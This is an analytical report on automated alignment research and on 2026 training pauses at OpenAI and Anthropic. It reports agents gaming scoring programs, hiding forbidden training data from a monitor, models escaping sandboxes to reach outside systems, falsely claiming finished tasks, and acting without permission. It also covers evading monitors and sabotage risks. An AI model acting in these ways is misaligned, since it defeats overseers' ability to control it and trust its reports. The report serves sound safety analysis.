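*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that corrects faults such as sycophancy and political bias by training the faulty model further, with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues then gave nine Claude agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They scored each method by how much of the performance gap between the weak and strong models it closed.

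Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including compute. At that price, half of Resolution's $108 million base grant would buy nearly 2.5 million agent-hours. That is a year's work for about 1,200 people, twice the number of technical safety researchers McAleese counted, though an hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a person's.

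The agents worked with small models of 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and their methods did not always transfer. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming. When the team tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise.

The agents also cheated. They could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. On the programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it was right, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents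 can't exploit.

### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour. They first published the work under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the tests penalise |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer to agree with the user |
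| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in a form meant to defeat safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or secret steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Saying something the model knows is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source text does not support |
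| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine what the model writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without admitting ignorance |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve an openly available model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The search lasted up to 48 hours.

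On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score of 100%. Raising a score from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this measure over three to five benchmarks, which rewards improvement on all of them. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the geometric mean is zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

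Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but not to come up with it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

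The researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. This comparison leaves out the cost of the chips used to train and test the models.

The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, so neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary treats this as a direct comparison. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the capability check, though a researcher might have fixed that after a single trial. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

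The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of cheap, repeated testing than for agents having better ideas than people.

The agents mostly improved methods from the research literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. Giving agents a human starting idea made no clear difference, although all of them had read the same earlier research. In two further runs, agents could use only methods that another model judged novel. In automated audits, the winning method was much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. These experiments don't test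 whether agents can find a concept that the field lacks.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training. The comparison used the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 had optimised for and covered only the ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to address many more.

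Across the main experiments, a monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents also tried to disguise forbidden training data from the model that approved their code. The researchers caught these cases partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, which an agent that put more effort into hiding its cheating might not do.

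### Will agents automate theory or experiments first?

Resolution is betting that theory will allow more automation than experiments alone. An agent that raises a safety score may have made the model safer, or it may have found a weakness in the test. Each step of a proof either follows from the previous ones or doesn't, and software can check this if the proof is written in a formal language. When it announced its grant, Resolution argued that theoretical research has "more sources of ground truth" than research that only tries to improve a metric.

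Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 100 are sound. An experimental test accepts 90% of the sound results and 20% of the unsound ones, leaving 90 sound and 180 unsound. If a theoretical check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the test's, 81 sound results and 36 unsound ones pass both. The share of results that are sound rises from 10% to 33% after one check and 69% after two. If both checks make the same mistakes, the share stays at 33% after the second.

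One of Resolution's aims is to prove that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low, given enough training time and data. Researchers have proved such asymptotic guarantees for some simple reinforcement-learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

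A program can verify such a proof even if the proof's assumptions don't describe a real model. For example, researchers might prove that two AI systems debating each other would settle into honest behaviour, but ordinary training might never reach that state. Resolution accepts that its theories will be simplified and that even a formal proof will need experimental support. It also says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models have worse judgement about this than the best researchers.

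The published evidence so far is stronger for experiments with clear scores, because agents have already improved models this way, while Resolution's programme has barely begun. Resolution points to recent AI successes in mathematics, including a counterexample to a famous geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. But that problem already had a precise statement, while theorists in AI safety often have to work out what to prove.

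In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith groups research by how people can check it. They check "number-go-up" research by seeing whether a measurement improves, and "normal science" by using experiments and mathematics. They can check "conceptual research", such as philosophy, only by thinking and arguing about the answer. On this view, proofs and well-designed experiments should be easier to automate than a new definition of what makes a system safe. Carlsmith thinks people have judged normal science well and conceptual research much less well.

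### Objections to handing over the problem

John Wentworth argues against delegation in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He describes a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The expert cannot get the client to understand why this is impossible. Wentworth thinks such an expert may deliver something that looks right but has hidden faults, or the two may wrongly believe they understand each other. In his view, people who asked an AI system to solve alignment would be similarly ignorant clients. He wants them to study the problem themselves so that they can judge the answers.

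One reply, from Christiano, is that checking work is usually much easier than doing it. Carlsmith also considers the reply that if people could solve alignment without AI, they would have to be able to recognise a correct solution, so perhaps they could also recognise one from a model. But researchers usually have good reason to believe that a colleague was trying to get a paper right. They may not have that reason with a model, so the same paper would need a stricter check if a model wrote it.

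Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that delegating safety research to AI models could fail even if the models have no hidden aims. Two of the paper's four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, have since helped found Resolution.

Researchers cannot safely observe whether a powerful model would cause a catastrophe, so they have to judge its safety from indirect evidence such as honesty tests. People sometimes misjudge this evidence in systematic ways. A model trained on human approval will repeat those errors and keep making the mistakes that reviewers miss. Models may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent setting up a test might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

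The errors can also add up when researchers combine many results. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be about one in ten. Papers by copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, and there may be too many papers for people to review carefully.

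In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Like Yudkowsky, Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers may not find theirs in time, because a company could release a dangerous model based on a mistaken assessment. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. Reviewers can catch most of these errors today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that to become harder as agents take on work with no clear answer.

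Carlsmith responds by proposing to automate the work in stages. Agents that are good at experiments could first do a lot of research on how to check conceptual work. For example, they could put subtle errors into philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar tests. Because the experimenters know the right answers, these tests could show which checking methods fail, but they would be less useful for showing that a method works when nobody knows the answer.

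The last objection is that a model with hidden aims, such as gaining power, might sabotage safety research or pretend to be worse at it than it is. People would then have to trust the model to do the research that should tell them whether they can trust it. Carlsmith describes three ways to avoid this problem. The earliest models able to do this work might not have such aims, researchers might detect and remove the aims, or they might use an untrusted model only for work they can check thoroughly. He finds the last option frightening and thinks it should be temporary.

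Some plans avoid the circularity by having each generation of models help align a slightly more capable one. The first generation still has to be trustworthy, and every step has to work. If each step had an independent 95% chance of success, all ten steps of a ten-step plan would succeed only about 60% of the time. Better checking methods could raise the odds at later steps, but an unnoticed failure would make every later assessment unreliable.

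### Does automation help capability research more?

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they help capability researchers. There are good reasons to expect a smaller benefit. Capability researchers have more measures of progress that are quick and reliable, so they can train agents on their work more easily and see sooner whether the agents have helped. If an agent ruins a training run, the company can usually try again. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and few examples for agents to learn from.

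An invented example shows how much the scores could matter. Suppose agents can do 80% of capability research and 40% of safety research, ten times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Capability research then becomes about 3.6 times as fast, and safety research only 1.6 times. Using twice the compute to double the agents' speed on safety work would barely change the 1.6. If better ways of checking results let agents do 60% of safety research, the 1.6 would rise to 2.2. In a case like this, a company could give safety much more compute and gain little until people had better ways to check the work.

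However, Carlsmith points out that many safety experiments need less compute than capability experiments, so a limit on experimental compute may slow automated safety research less. Companies also want agents that can do business planning, product design and other work that has no clear score. If companies learn to check that work, safety researchers can use the same methods, and so can capability researchers.

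The advantage of experiments that need little compute may not last. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when a model works independently for days. On one chip, 150 attempts take 75 hours at 30 minutes each, but would take 450 days at three days each. Automated safety research would then need much more compute to try the same number of ideas, and could fall behind capability research that has quicker tests.

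Companies decide how much of this compute safety gets. In the July week that Anthropic described, safety received 12% of the compute for research driven by AI systems, twice its share of all research compute. That suggests Anthropic's safety researchers were relying on agents at least as much as its capability researchers were. Outside researchers also depend on the companies for access to the best models. Resolution expects that companies may keep some of those models to themselves for long periods, or share them only with organisations that have strong security.

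Carlsmith says this plan could fail even if the models are good enough, for example because it gets too little compute, staff or attention from managers. Time could also run out. If automated safety research takes six months to check a model and automated capability research produces a new one every three months, a company that never waits will fall further behind on its checks with each new model. Carlsmith therefore thinks slowing capability research would remain valuable even after agents can do safety research as well as the best people.

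## Has unfinished safety work slowed AI development?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed work because they thought their models or defences were not safe enough. Some of these decisions followed incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and reached other organisations' computers. Others were precautions or responses to poor test results. The companies decided for themselves when to stop and start again.

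### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Axios, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

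The second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found a way to the internet through almost every service that OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and now trains its most advanced models offline. This restriction has no end date and could slow development more than the pause did, because the models can't practise on the live web.

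Outsiders can't easily tell whether the repairs are complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the patches.

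In late September, OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the new model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, as the blogger Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning, so the pre-training is not wasted.

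### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments after its models entered outside systems during tests. An error had left a partner's test environment connected to the internet. The pause lasted several weeks, according to a company post of 31 August.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company's S-1 prospectus of 26 October disclosed that Anthropic had also put off pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect the model's weights, or parameters, from theft. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that pre-training of the next frontier model would start in January instead of November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that this delay is at least six weeks long and gives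 the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment as the reasons. The two announcements may describe the same delay. If they don't, Anthropic has postponed pre-training by at least ten weeks in total.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests. It had limited its own staff's use of one model as well. The release pause and the six-week delay affect different models, though Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats them as one measure. The pause can't have stopped every launch that autumn, since Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

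| What stopped | For how long | Main cause | Resumed by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Weak containment and monitoring | Yes |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | Configuration error | Yes, offline |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Failed alignment tests | No |
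| Anthropic's riskier training environments | Several weeks | Test environment left online | Unclear |
| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Weight security and alignment | No, planned for January |
| General release of new Anthropic models | Until classifiers improve | Classifiers below the company's standard | No |

### Would more research have prevented the delays?

Much of the lost time went to security engineering. Closing network gaps and protecting files from theft mostly requires known methods and enough skilled people to apply them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. More engineers could presumably have fixed these problems sooner, but a better theory of alignment would not have fixed any.

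But a configuration error is much more serious when the model will exploit it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on sandboxes and security during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. If researchers knew how to train a model that reliably respected its limits, OpenAI might have fixed the September error without stopping anything. Missing research therefore indirectly contributed even to delays that engineers ended. Nobody knows how much research would have prevented them.

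GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest failure of alignment itself, but it isn't clear that OpenAI lacked an idea for how to fix it. OpenAI's previous model had done better on the same tests, and the company expects further training of the same base model to be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues' agents also found a training method that made small models much less deceptive. If similar methods work on GPT-6.1 Astra, more testing and compute could have shortened the delay. Faults that keep returning after each round of training would be better evidence of a gap in understanding.

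Every case was also a management choice. The pre-training delay is the clearest example, because Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. Anthropic could have started in November with the protections it had, but it chose a higher standard. Whether safety work counts as "unfinished" depends on the standard a company sets, so a less cautious company with the same research would not have delayed.

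### How much time did the companies lose?

OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days total 25 days, which is about 7% of a year and almost as long as the gap it had planned between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and announced Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, so a six-week delay is about 60% of its recent interval between versions. However, companies can release several versions from one base model. A delay in pre-training postpones the next base model, and companies start new base models less often than they release versions.

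According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up nearly half its lead, but it would matter less to the long-run pace of progress. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, losing six weeks of progress would leave a model's time horizon about 28% shorter than it would otherwise be on that date.

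Even that probably overstates the loss. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing. The company can also use chips meant for pre-training to run experiments or serve customers. A later start may also allow a larger run, since a company whose compute grows fourfold a year has about 17% more after six weeks.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that lost six weeks to unfinished safety work would still make far more progress than it had the year before, because the remaining 46 weeks would produce as much as 92 weeks at the old speed.

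Moving staff may slow AI development more than the delay does. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of capability research. One hundred people is about a sixth of the technical safety staff McAleese counted across the field in 2025. If the employees who move stay in those jobs after January, capability research will have fewer people even once pre-training has begun.

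### Reasons not to wait

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

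If every company followed such a rule, only the leader would wait, and only until the others began to catch up. The delay announced in November is consistent with this, because Anthropic was in a strong position. In late September, Mowshowitz had argued that Claude Opus 5.5 put the company far enough ahead to hold back its next large models for a while.

Anthropic told investors that it needs more capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models and weaken its competitive position, as The Indian Express (2026) reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down alone. The November announcement went further, though Amodei described his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

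As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This requirement allows directors to accept a costly delay and gives them a reason to do so, but it doesn't specify when they should.

The federal government has not closed the gap. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Some competitors have also kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

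### Safety cases before training

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants, for example, may have to make one before starting a reactor. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September, applies the idea to reinforcement learning. A developer would have to give good reasons to believe that a training run will stay under control.

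The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a three-part plan. For alignment, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, track how often models recognise tests, and block further training if that rate exceeds a set limit. Automatic graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model marked down for bad intentions could learn to hide them and still act on them. For containment, developers should have models from the current run attack the sandbox. For monitoring, they should keep records that agents can't alter and use a system that automatically pauses a run when it detects dangerous behaviour.

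By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. Safety work is thus a regular condition of progress at OpenAI, whereas earlier it had mainly caused delays after something went wrong.

The main weakness is that OpenAI writes its own safety cases and decides whether they are good enough. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a board committee oversees the process, but neither is a regulator. The September guidelines also leave out deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar behaviour. Mowshowitz thinks the full version would be far better than current practice but doesn't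 know whether it would be enough. If nobody knows what counts as adequate evidence, a company can meet the requirement with a weak argument, or a strict reviewer can block every run.

### Amodei's plan and the employees' letter

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to study for dangerous behaviour. Researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models, so he thinks another year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A six-week delay is only 6–12% of that extra time.

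He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that democratic governments and companies set common limits on the pace of progress, and that the United States seek agreement with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns these proposals into five principles for a law. The law would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and let a qualified agency block models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety. He proposes no values for the thresholds.

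The speed limit would be a waiting period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new, more capable model for research on later models, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so the company would lose only what the new one adds. If the new model made research 20% faster, a 14-day wait would delay the work by about two days and a 90-day wait by 15.

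A 90-day wait would have been longer than the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so Anthropic would have announced the newer model before it could use the older one for research. The rule would matter most if AI systems could build their successors without people, because it would limit them to at most about four generations a year, however fast they worked.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but thinks companies could probably satisfy it on paper without much difficulty. A developer can write a risk report that meets the rules and reveals little, and audits achieve nothing unless somebody can act on a bad result. He also says evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block training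 would help ensure that somebody can act on a bad audit, but only if the regulators had the staff and evidence to use that power.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects to giving officials the power to stop AI development. He argues that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling those officials. He also expects large companies to shape the rules to keep competitors out. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so it would spare small firms at first, but it could still discourage them from growing into competitors. The plan also depends on China not catching up while American companies wait. To prevent that, Amodei would keep export controls on chips and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of data centres.

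AI company employees have made their own appeal in an open letter on pacing the frontier, which Amodei links to. A letter can't bind an employer, but staff have some influence because companies compete to hire them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would make the practice look more important to recruits than it is.

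### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI made a rival proposal on the day Amodei published his second essay. It wants the industry to agree on capability limits that developers may pass only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards.

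It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Gopher and Chinchilla had almost the same predicted loss but clearly different exam scores, so a small error in measuring perplexity could hide a large difference in ability. Later training causes a bigger problem. If Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 share a base model, as ChinaTalk reports, both would count as equally capable under a limit on the base model's perplexity.

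OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't check the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI recommends using other tests as well, but doesn't say who would enforce the limits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could at least agree on the tests.

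### When safety work makes models more useful

Companies have a commercial reason to fix some safety problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as fairly ordinary, because the model would not have been good for users. If an agent does an hour's work but its user needs 30 minutes to check its report, it saves the user only half an hour. Honesty training can make the agent more valuable by removing the need for that check, even if the agent gets no better at the work itself. Training on human preferences likewise helped turn language models into usable assistants.

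Better monitoring can also let a company give its agents more access and harder jobs. Even OpenAI's escape tests helped people outside the company, because its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Protecting weights from theft does little for users directly, but it stops a rival from getting an expensive model for nothing, so Anthropic's pre-training delay partly served its own commercial interests.

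Misuse safeguards involve a harder trade-off. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier blocks 95 of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones, or 99 requests. Further research could reduce these mistakes and make the model safer and more useful. But even a perfect classifier would cost Anthropic some sales. The company estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.
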